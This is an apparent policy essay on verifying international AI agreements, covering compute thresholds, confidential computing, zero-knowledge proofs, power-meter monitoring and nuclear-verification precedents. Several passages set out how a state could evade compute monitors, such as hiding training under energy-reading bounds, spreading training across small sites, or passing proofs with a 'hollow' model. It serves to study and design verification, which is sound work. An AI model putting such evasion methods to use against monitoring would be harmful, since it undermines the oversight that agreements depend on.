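Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos at remote sites, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

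Coe and Vaynman credit the same breakthrough to better satellites, so Vaynman has published two explanations for it. The two explanations are compatible, since the satellites had to be good enough and the rockets different enough. For AI, the explanation based on silos is more encouraging, because the rockets differed as a result of deployment decisions that had nothing to do with arms control.

Biotechnology became harder to inspect as its uses spread. It had few uses until the 1950s, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 dealt only with the most visible one by banning biological weapons in war. Molecular biology then spread through medicine, farming and industry. An article in War on the Rocks, a US national security magazine, gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The factory's other processes may be commercially valuable. An inspector can't tell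 from outside what the fermenter is making, but might learn trade secrets by going in.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone, and it still has no inspectors. When the United States rejected the draft verification protocol in July 2001, it argued that inspections would not catch cheating and would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. Both objections fit the theory closely. But the talks also failed for ordinary political reasons, including a dispute over export controls, according to War on the Rocks.

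Chemical weapons are a difficult case for Vaynman and Volpe's argument. Their data score chemical technology the same as modern biotechnology. Military and civilian uses of both are hard to tell apart, and both are rare in armed forces and common in the economy. Yet they place chemical technology outside the dead zone, next to nuclear technology, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections, though chemical companies pressed for limits on them to protect trade secrets. Something other than these properties must explain why that treaty got inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention did not. The chemical case also suggests that widespread civilian use of AI does not rule out inspection. It is less reassuring about military secrets, because AI is becoming more widespread in armed forces than nerve gas ever was.

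### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe returned to AI in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues' volume, which also contains Brundage's proposal for minimum standards. They call an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. States accepted nuclear inspectors because inspecting a power plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. To verify a rule about a foundation model, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, its training data and plans for its use. They think the damage to security from disclosing these would outweigh the benefits of restraint in any political climate.

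They would therefore stop trying to control AI itself and focus on keeping AI-enabled weapons recognisable. AI is already making this harder. An autonomous warship needs no cabins or life support, so a navy could fit missiles to a cargo vessel that looks like any other. Armed forces could convert a network of farm drones for reconnaissance or attack in hours instead of months. But governments can also make weapons easier to recognise, as they did by accident with missile silos.

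Their proposal is a cartel of leading states and companies that would set standards for military AI:

- Military systems would carry a cryptographic watermark, which civilian systems would not need.
- They would run on dedicated chips or isolated networks.
- They would reach decisions in ways that people can follow and audit.
- Members would supply advanced military AI only to countries that adopted the same standards.

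The precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on rules for nuclear exports and apply stricter ones to outsiders. India, for example, could not buy sensitive technology until it won an exemption in 2008. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could impose AI standards alone, because DeepSeek built competitive models despite American chip controls. A deal between the United States and China would not be enough either, because other governments and private companies matter too much.

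They expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Certified timber sells for more. US chemical firms supported their treaty partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. In the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, governments provide customs checks that no company could organise. AI companies would have similar motives, particularly because armed forces are valuable customers.

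Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time, and that companies will publicise their breakthroughs in order to sell them. The cartel also depends on any secret lead being short and bringing only a limited advantage. In particular, the first state to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work) must not be able to use it to eliminate its rivals. Blurring the line between civilian and military systems must not bring a lasting advantage either, and the rules must not expose company secrets. They accept that if these conditions fail, the temptation to cheat could prevent any agreement.

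These assumptions are hard to meet. Progress is less visible if companies keep their strongest models for internal use. MIRI's researchers fear a sudden and decisive advance, and the cartel depends on that not happening.

The proposal also faces the same trade-off. A watermark would identify the military systems of states that comply, but a state that cheats could leave it out and call the system civilian. Vaynman and Volpe answer that early standards would make covert programmes expensive, and that members would audit military systems and monitor the sites where people develop them. Such audits need much the same access that, according to their own theory, states refuse to give.

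### Other objections to the nuclear model

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive and the UN Secretary-General both proposed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023) responded in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by Chatham House, a London think tank. They conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI because AI is software, whereas a nuclear weapon needs materials that inspectors can detect from tiny traces. They acknowledge that training can require supercomputers but do not discuss inspecting them. They prefer staged product launches with audits, on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration, and an international scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

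Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that access to chips cannot be restricted the way access to uranium can. Smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up, and better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A free model slightly behind the best may be enough for most military and criminal purposes. They concede that superintelligence might be an exception, but call it an unproven idea.

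This is a strong argument against trying to keep other countries from getting AI. It applies less to an agreement under which the United States and China both limit their training runs, because inspectors would need to know where the chips are but wouldn't have to deny them to anyone. Smuggling would still matter, because a chip that gets past customs can also be missing from an inspector's register.

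### When arms control succeeds

Scharre and Lamberth are more hopeful about narrow limits. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 article based on their CNAS study, they judge an agreement by its desirability and feasibility.

Desirability sets a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes cruelty, indiscriminate effects and the danger of destabilising international politics. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states have banned only the chemical ones because they are far less useful. Feasibility depends on four things:

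- The rule is clear. Complete bans tend to last better in wartime than rules that allow some uses.
- States can actually comply. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and restraint over bombing cities collapsed.
- States can verify that others are complying.
- Few countries need to take part.

AI does poorly on most of these criteria. Many armed forces expect it to be decisive, nobody has a precise definition of it, and it is widely available. Verification is also weak because a government can update its software as soon as the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that a ban on all military AI is unworkable and would instead limit things that outsiders can see. For example, states worried about swarms of intelligent drones could ban all small armed drones, intelligent or not. States could also agree on how autonomous ships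 should behave near other vessels. Vaynman and Volpe likewise suggested in 2023 that states might regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, though a victim could then respond only after the damage was done.

Lamberth and Scharre's other option is to restrict large-scale computing power. They think this could work even if some chips escaped the restrictions, because a violator would need a very large number of them. But in their detailed recommendations, they want the United States to control the supply and keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. Beijing is unlikely to sign an agreement on those terms.

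Other specialists also want to apply arms control to AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

### Models, weapons and data centres

The two camps are often talking about different things. Vaynman and Volpe are concerned with AI models and the weapons that use them, while the compute proposals are about data centres. The camps also differ on what is urgent. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, complain that AI researchers often focus on superintelligence when military applications already need regulation.

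Coe and Vaynman make an argument that supports the compute side. They argue that a ban on producing nuclear material is much easier to verify without exposing other secrets than a ban on turning the material into bombs. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants that are hard to disguise. A state could build the bombs quickly at any of many military bases and pass the work off as conventional explosives testing. Large training runs resemble the production of nuclear material in this respect, and military applications of AI resemble the work on the bases.

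If a treaty limited all large training runs, inspectors would not have to tell civilian models from military ones, but society would give up the benefits of larger civilian models. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach, with a ceiling that applies to every developer. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers of the 1930s could similarly have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian ones included. Violations would have been easy to spot, but the economy would have lost its lorries and tractors. The alternative is to exempt civilian work. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a scheme to track only the computing power used for military AI. Inspectors would then have to know which work was military, which would put the agreement back in the dead zone.

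How far a universal limit escapes the dead zone depends on where states set it. If the threshold is high, the relevant data centres are, like warships, important to the economy but large enough to recognise from outside. States have limited such technologies using their own intelligence gathering or carefully restricted inspections. A ceiling as low as MIRI's would be harder to check from outside, because the few hundred chips needed to break it would fit in an ordinary-looking building.

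The dead-zone argument still applies fully to rules on how a model behaves or how an army uses it. Even Harack and colleagues largely accept the argument for AI in weapons. It also applies to the parts of Brundage's minimum standards that inspectors could check only by examining software.

A single data centre may hold a company's most valuable model, its customers' records and work for the armed forces, whereas a nuclear power plant contains little of interest to a spy outside the nuclear field. Counting chips or reading a power meter reveals much less than examining code, so an agreement on compute is more promising the less its inspectors need to see inside the machines.

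## Whether inspectors can check compliance without learning secrets

AI safety researchers mostly treat leaked secrets as an engineering problem, and think better chips, cryptography and monitoring devices could reduce leaks to a tolerable level. Many arms control scholars think engineering can reduce leaks but not eliminate them. The two sides also tend to have different secrets in mind. Baker and colleagues want to protect models, data and code, above all from theft. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, also counts facts about national power as secrets: how quickly a state can mobilise its computing capacity, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national-security work. Encryption can protect a model's weights, but a state that truthfully reports how many chips a site is running still reveals some of these other facts.

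According to an article in Lawfare, one reason for optimism is that both sides can read an automated inspector's code before it runs, while they cannot check a human inspector this way. The article still calls AI verification possible but "not trivial".

### Five ways to limit what inspectors learn

| Remedy | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | What a state that holds the chips could still do |
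|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The result of a test that both sides approved | The model | Attack the chip physically to read its contents or fake its reports |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whether one precise claim about a computation is true | The model, data and code behind the claim | Do other work that the proof does not cover |
| Tamper-evident monitors | Coarse measurements such as power use or traffic volume | What the chips are calculating | Disguise the work or interfere with the sensor |
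| Programmable hardware guarantees | That the agreed rules are active on each chip | Everything the chips do within the rules | Defeat the protective enclosure or exploit a hidden flaw in the design |
| Neutral data centres | The result of a test in a building that both sides guard | The model | Bring in a different model from the one it uses at home |

**Confidential computing** is a feature of the newest AI chips that shields a program and its data from outside access, even by the machine's owner. To test a model this way, the developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the test questions, and both review the code that will run the test. Each then learns only the final result. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code it ran. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says confidential computing already works for some kinds of verification but is unlikely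 to be secure against everything a state could do.

The first pilots still require a lot of trust, even between friendly parties. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one involving Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and AVERI, the institute where Brundage works. Judging by Nvidia's measurements on H100s, the protection added less than 5 per cent to the computing required, and the main expense was legal agreements and code review. But AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code, because some was proprietary. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation. An evaluator working with Google can accept these conditions, but a rival government probably could not.

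**Zero-knowledge proofs** rely on mathematics instead of a protected chip. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the general form, in which a prover convinces a verifier that some hidden data *w* exists for which D(x, w) = 1, where D is a checking program and x is information both sides can see. For a compute limit, w could be the full record of a training run. x would be the limit and a sealed commitment to the record, so that the developer could not change the record later. D would output 1 if the sealed record added up to fewer operations than the limit. The inspector would learn that the training run stayed under the limit, but not the exact total or anything about the code.

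Such proofs have several practical problems:

- They are expensive. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, expect only narrow uses in AI unless there is a breakthrough.
- Cheaper methods may give up some secrecy. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to the whole calculation and then opens individual entries for the verifier. Each opening reveals a real value and leaves the others sealed.
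- The claim itself can leak. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) points out that if only one possible system fits the public specification, anyone who can verify the proof could in principle reconstruct that system.
- A valid proof may concern the wrong thing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, cite work showing that a "hollow" model can cheaply pass zero-knowledge proofs about AI outputs.

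The proof also covers only the sealed record. It cannot show that this record includes everything the chips did, so inspectors would still need some physical check on the machines.

**Programmable hardware guarantees** could stop violations as well as detect them. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse describe a secure processor that monitors what passes to and from an AI chip and blocks forbidden work, such as taking part in a training run above the ceiling. This check happens inside the machine, so the chip does not have to report its activity to anyone. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the chip would disable itself. A quorum of the parties would have to approve any change to the rules.

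Manufacturers have used secure enclosures to protect cryptographic processors for more than 20 years. But a state with thousands of AI chips would have an unusual advantage as an attacker, because it could practise on some of them and destroy them in the process. Governments would also have to search the designs for backdoors. And an owner would have to let foreign governments help decide what its chips may do, which is a sovereignty problem even if no secrets leak. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification device that doubles as an enforcement tool.

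**Neutral data centres** depend least on the chips' own defences, because guards from both sides can stop the owner from tampering with the hardware. But they don't prove that the model inside is the one the developer uses. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the Scher and Thiergart study predicts that basic techniques for detecting a weaker model substituted for it will be available soon.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design meant to work without any chip that both sides must trust. Taps record the network traffic, and each side then reruns declared work on computers it trusts. If the results agree, the parties release the finding through a controlled channel. Air gaps and memory wiping are meant to stop anything else from leaving. The design is still at the working-paper stage. The inspecting side's computers would have to process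 the developer's secrets, so protecting them depends entirely on controlling what leaves the room.

### What a power meter can rule out

Monitors that report only coarse measurements seem like the easiest compromise, because a power reading reveals nothing about a model's code. Kimpson and colleagues tested how much hidden work inspectors could rule out from such a reading if the owner tried to deceive them.

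The difficulty is that an arithmetic operation does not have a fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the numbers involved, the precision of the arithmetic, and the chip's voltage. An owner can do the declared work cheaply, then spend the energy saved on undeclared work while the total still looks honest. The energy reading allows hidden work of up to

H = [(r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE] / r_hidden

Here C is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each could plausibly use. ΔE is the uncertainty about energy overheads such as cooling and idle chips, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the machine time left over.

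Suppose the declared work takes up half of a machine's capacity and uses somewhere between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, while hidden work in a less precise 8-bit format uses 0.5. Ignoring overheads, the owner could hide work equal to half the machine's capacity. The machine would have time for this, because it could do twice that amount at 8-bit speed in the idle half of the period.

On Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst-case bound on hidden work was 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. It can exceed 100 per cent because capacity is measured in the declared format and hidden work can use a faster one. The bound is deliberately cautious, since it combines conditions that a real machine may not be able to meet together. But a schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work could still hide at least 41 per cent.

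Kimpson and colleagues then gave the verifier additional knowledge or abilities, such as knowing the precision of the declared arithmetic or being able to rerun the declared work under observed operating conditions. With the most restrictive set of conditions, the bound fell to 5.9 per cent.

A site with 20,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at peak speed. If the same percentages held there, the evasion schedule could hide about 6 × 10^25 of them. Even the tightest bound would leave room to hide 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just below a threshold of 10^25 and far above MIRI's ceiling of 10^24.

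These results support the arms control side in one respect, because the meter that revealed the least information also provided the weakest proof, and the improvement came from extra access. They do not show that this access must expose secrets, since the reruns could take place in a neutral data centre. The experiment also made inspection easier in some ways by assuming that the meter was perfect, that nobody had tampered with it, and that the declared work really happened. It left electromagnetic, acoustic and thermal measurements for later research.

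### How nuclear scientists tried to hide a warhead's design

Nuclear inspectors have faced a version of this problem for decades. A treaty that limited warheads, and not just the missiles and bombers that carry them, would need a way to confirm that the object in a container is a warhead, but the obvious measurements would reveal its materials and design. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), many experts argue that the NPT prohibits disclosing such information. Nuclear-armed states also fear that disclosure would weaken deterrence.

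One answer is an information barrier, a device that measures the object but shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. Both sides then have to trust the device. The host worries that it secretly stores the readings, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to pass everything.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a warhead is real without the measurement revealing its design. Imagine that a real warhead lets 600 neutrons through to a detector. The host secretly preloads the detector with a count of 400, so the final reading is 1,000. The inspector knows in advance that the reading should be 1,000 and learns neither of the numbers that produced it. A fake lets a different number of neutrons through, so the total is wrong. To stop the host from preparing a special preload for a fake, the inspector randomly chooses which preloaded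 detectors to use on the tested object and which to use on a reference warhead. Researchers at Princeton later tried the approach on steel and aluminium cubes instead of warheads.

The method has progressed, but it still needs a reference warhead that the inspector believes is real. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports the first end-to-end demonstration of a warhead check with no digital parts, which removes the software and digital chips in which either side might hide something. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) instead propose a "Warhead Passport" that would let states track warheads through sealed records and zero-knowledge proofs, without intrusive physical inspection.

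No treaty has adopted any of these methods. None has included warhead verification at all, so Mayhew and colleagues had to simulate negotiations on it in a tabletop exercise. Negotiators had the easier option of counting missiles, so the lack of adoption does not prove that the methods fail, but it does show that a method can go unused in treaties for a very long time after it has been shown to work. Governments have occasionally accepted revealing some secret information instead. In the Black Sea experiment of 1989, the Soviet Union invited independent American scientists to measure the gamma rays from one of its nuclear weapons.

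Compliance is harder to check for AI than for warheads in one way. An inspector can measure a warhead, but a finished calculation leaves no physical trace on a chip, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note. Inspectors therefore need records or live monitoring, and most designs for these rely on the kind of electronics that warhead researchers have worked to eliminate. Cankaya responds to the same distrust of electronics by trying to avoid shared chips, though each side would still use its own.

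### Better monitoring and better spying

Jane Vaynman, who helped develop the dead-zone theory, argued in a 2021 article, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, that even a device that works perfectly may reveal too much to a rival. New sensors and automated analysis can help states check an agreement without sending people into sensitive places, but they can also help states learn things unrelated to the agreement. An inspected state therefore wants proof that it can control what monitors collect, not just a promise that inspectors will ignore unrelated information.

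Daley applies this to AI by imagining an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare any training run above a set size before starting it and allow the run to be monitored. The purpose would be to give warning, so neither country would have to stop developing AI.

Even if the chips send only short signed reports, the timing of those reports over several months could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps could reveal how reliable a country's computing capacity is. An analyst could combine the reports with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and scientific publications. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems might extract from the stored data.

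From this Daley derives a feedback loop:

1. A state fears that its rival will draw unrelated conclusions from monitoring data, so it restricts the data.
2. With less data, the rival is less certain that the state is complying.
3. Better analysis recovers some of that certainty, but it also makes the unrelated conclusions harder to limit. The inspected state starts to plan for the worst case.
4. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government or parliament use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
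5. The higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear of spying.

AI speeds up the loop because it improves the analysis and because new algorithms can make a limit on computing power outdated. A more capable monitor could therefore make an agreement less likely.

The loop is plausible, but Daley has no case in which it ran from start to finish. US-Soviet inspections expanded between the INF Treaty and START I despite the fear of spying, which partly contradicts the loop. But those inspections dealt mainly with missiles and their bases, which are much easier to separate from the rest of an economy than data centres are.

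### Daley's test of filterability

Daley's remedy is a design requirement called filterability. The system must separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal, and the inspected state must be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Designers would have to say which attackers they were defending against, limit how long anyone keeps the data, and test what leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other sources. Daley says filterability that holds up against a state is still "conjecture", and that no such system could limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere.

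Some parts of an inspection system that protects secrets already exist. Recent research on minimal disclosure, which Daley cites, is useful evidence that engineers can measure and reduce leakage, because it did both in six verification tasks. The tasks were narrow, though, and Daley does not think they establish filterability for a whole inspection system that a state is working against.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a system in which an AI auditor examines private code inside a secure part of a chip and answers the verifier's questions without showing the code. In tests, the system correctly told compliant code from non-compliant code. A budget on questions limits the leak to about 80 bits per session, or roughly ten characters of text, but a thousand sessions could leak 10 kilobytes. Even a small leak can matter, since a single bit can reveal whether a data centre works for the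 armed forces. One version of the system also sends some of the private data to the company that provides the AI auditor.

The demand for a record of every disclosure looks easier to meet. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a design in which, before releasing any data, a service must log what it will disclose, whose data it is and who will receive it. If it cannot write the log entry, it must not release the data. When users ask for their records, any deletion or alteration must show up as an error. The design is meant for users of AI services, but an inspected state could want the same guarantee. The log would let the state see what was disclosed, but the disclosure could still do harm.

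### Accepting the leak

Some AI safety proposals would share verification data unfiltered. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the coalition's technical body would pass every declaration, inspection result and monitoring record to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues state explicitly that it would not filter or withhold information from them. Secrecy would depend on staff, who could face criminal penalties for leaks. Daley rejects a similar reliance on inspectors, but the arrangement means that neither great power has to depend on someone else's summary.

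AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors from competing nations inside AI companies. They would see as much of a company's operations as its chief information security officer does, but would have no authority over them. They could check compliance with detailed rules that power meters cannot verify, including a ban on using AI to automate AI research. The article accepts that this would make the companies transparent to auditors from rival nations, but argues that the exposure may not be much worse than the leaks they already suffer.

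That argument is stronger for commercial secrets than for military ones. If a company's methods reach its competitors within months anyway, an inspector who learns them does little extra harm. This reasoning does not apply to classified work on the same chips, or to weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war.

### Tests that could change minds

The UN board's experts disagree about whether useful hardware checks between rival states are two years away or impossible. According to the board, the checks can succeed only if the hardware detects and responds to tampering, several countries audit it for backdoors, and the supply chain is secure enough that nobody can alter a chip before it reaches its enclosure.

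The pilots and measurements so far are consistent with both opinions. The confidential-computing pilots involved willing participants. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a determined cheat but measured only how much work the cheat could hide, not what secrets the inspector could extract.

A more persuasive trial would test detection and secrecy on the same machines. One team, with a state's resources and months of physical access, would try to hide a training run. Another would try to learn secrets from the inspector's output, including by combining it with satellite images and purchase records. If the monitors found the hidden run and the second team learned almost nothing, arms control sceptics would have much less reason to expect the trade-off to be as severe as it was for satellites and biotechnology. If the second team inferred military or industrial facts from data the designers considered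 harmless, or if every fix required more access, AI safety researchers would have reason to doubt that better engineering could solve the problem.

Researchers on both sides want to run joint tests. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing for AI. These could begin as unofficial exercises or as parallel national ones.

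## What an agreement should count when the same chips serve every use

Negotiators have to decide what inspectors should measure before engineers can build a device that measures it discreetly. A missile treaty can name the missile it covers, but a company can train a medical assistant and a planner for air strikes on the same chips, and may adapt both from the same model. An AI agreement therefore has to count a proxy for the danger. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) notes that regulation can apply to access to a technology, or to the development, production or use of weapons. It says broad bans on AI are unlikely to succeed because AI has so many applications.

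Specialists have suggested four main things to count:

- **Computing power** is the choice of MIRI's researchers and of most people who design verification schemes. Epoch AI considers the compute used in training a useful proxy for a model's capabilities. The EU's AI Act already relies on this proxy, with a threshold of 10^25 operations.
- **Model capabilities** are closer to the danger itself. Among several options, Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, suggests prohibiting models with high-risk abilities such as self-replication, and having states test one another's models.
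- **Military applications** are the priority for Lamberth and Scharre and for Fujimoto and Benz, because armed forces are already adopting AI. Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, would govern civilian and military uses alike through existing bodies, such as the agencies that set aviation and telecommunications standards.
- **Research** is what Aaron Scher of MIRI would limit alongside compute, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips.

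Whether an agreement should limit compute or weapons depends partly on what people fear. A compute limit covers a powerful general-purpose model no matter who owns it, but misses the small, specialised models that Hickey says armed forces mostly used in 2024. A limit on weapons covers those but misses the general-purpose model.

Nuclear negotiators had an easier time choosing what to count. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from spent fuel, so inspectors can treat either activity as a warning. The distinction is less clear than the article suggests, since France separates plutonium for civilian fuel, but no stage of AI production is nearly as specific to weapons.

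### How inspectors told two sealed missiles apart

Arms control negotiators have dealt with lookalikes before. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 km was far above the 5,500 km maximum for missiles the treaty covered. Their first stages looked alike, and Article VI of the treaty, in the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), made special provision for a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into bases for the SS-25, which travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that a canister might conceal an SS-20.

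The solution relied on the warheads. An SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 carried one, so they emitted different patterns of neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure:

1. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors visited one base of each type and took benchmark readings, which their Soviet escorts confirmed.
2. On later inspections they measured only the outside of each canister, while the Soviet side watched and recorded the same data.
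3. If a reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, the missile passed. Otherwise the Soviet side had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. If three warheads emit roughly three times as many neutrons as one, an SS-20 would exceed the SS-25 benchmark by about 200 per cent, so the margin could be generous.

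The treaty used a similarly narrow check at the Votkinsk missile plant. American inspectors could watch the gates day and night for up to 13 years and patrol the perimeter, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but they could not go inside.

Neutron measurements were also a proxy, since they showed the number of warheads rather than the type of missile. The proxy worked because the SS-25 carried one warhead year after year and a random opening could reveal cheating.

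### Whether AI has a comparable signature

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, contrast the same case with AI. Independent experts can repeat a neutron measurement and judge it against an objective standard, but no measurement of an AI system can yet show what harm it might do.

AI has physical signatures, but they help an inspector answer only some questions. Hickey distinguishes four: where the chips are, whether they are running large general-purpose models, whether they are training a model or only using one, and whether the purpose is civilian or military. Power use, water use and heat help with the first three but much less with the last, because chips have so many legitimate uses. Hickey expects chips used in the field to differ from those in data centres, since armed forces value durability and reliability over speed. But intelligence analysts and weapons designers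 can use ordinary commercial chips.

The closest match to the neutron reading is therefore the electricity and heat of a very large training run. Inspectors could measure a run that produced a dangerous model and use the reading as a benchmark, as they did at the two missile bases. Unlike the SS-25 benchmark, this one would soon be out of date, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute.

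### How better methods wear down a threshold

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls vary widely. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year. The top figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, in which Scher tracked the model that reached each of several scores on a capability index with the least compute. Sixtyfold is a weighted average of the resulting trends, and their median is sixteenfold. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6-fold.

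These researchers measure different things. Gundlach holds training data and model size fixed, while Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better data. A treaty has to account for every route to a capability, so the broader estimates are more relevant, but they are also less reliable. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers can tune models to do well on tests, and few companies disclose how much compute they use.

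A threshold might last longer than the broad estimates imply, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment that Ho describes, the design behind modern language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern is general, a ceiling on compute would also keep developers from the largest gains in efficiency, though it would do less to limit gains from better data.

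Suppose a model with some dangerous capability takes 10^25 operations to train, and the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. After two years it is 10^25 ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10^24. If the threshold were still 10^25, developers could train the model using about a ninth of the compute allowed.

The next table shows the effect on inspections, assuming 90-day runs on H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed. The last column shows how many sites, each just large enough for one run, a million chips could fill. Investigators might fail to trace roughly that many chips.

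| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold after two years | H100s for one run | Power | Most hidden sites possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 310 |
| 1.6-fold | 3.9 × 10^24 | 1,300 | 1.8 MW | 800 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 360 | 0.5 MW | 2,800 |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 32 | 45 kW | 31,000 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1 | about 1 kW | 1 million |

The last column gives upper limits, not forecasts, because most untraced chips are probably doing ordinary work. But a threefold yearly fall multiplies the number of possible hiding places by nine in two years. Even the sites in the first row are too small for satellites to identify reliably.

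The amount of declared work would also grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts 24 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2024 and projects 165 above the same threshold by the end of 2028. Lowering the threshold would add smaller developers and sites.

MIRI's much lower ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would face the same problem sooner. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, the ceiling would have to drop to 10^22 within two years. Three H100s could do that much training in about 90 days, and the draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 without monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained at their ceiling will be more capable by the time any agreement takes effect, perhaps much more. They would let the parties change the thresholds, but they rely mainly on restricting research to slow these gains.

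### What a training threshold does not count

**Longer computation when a model runs.** A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by running it for longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing training threshold creates a duty for this stage, called inference. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, inference capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. These figures do not show how far extra inference can raise a model's abilities.

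*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's potential. Inspectors would find inference awkward to count because, unlike a training run, it continues for as long as people use the model. The total could reflect the model's popularity more than its danger. Barnett finds it reassuring that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference, developers may need large clusters that inspectors already monitor. But a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch far smaller sites.

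In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that a well-funded developer could exceed current legal thresholds by spreading training over sites too small to require registration. The estimated hardware cost is tens of millions of dollars for 10^25 operations and billions for 10^26. Rahman recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed, tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers.

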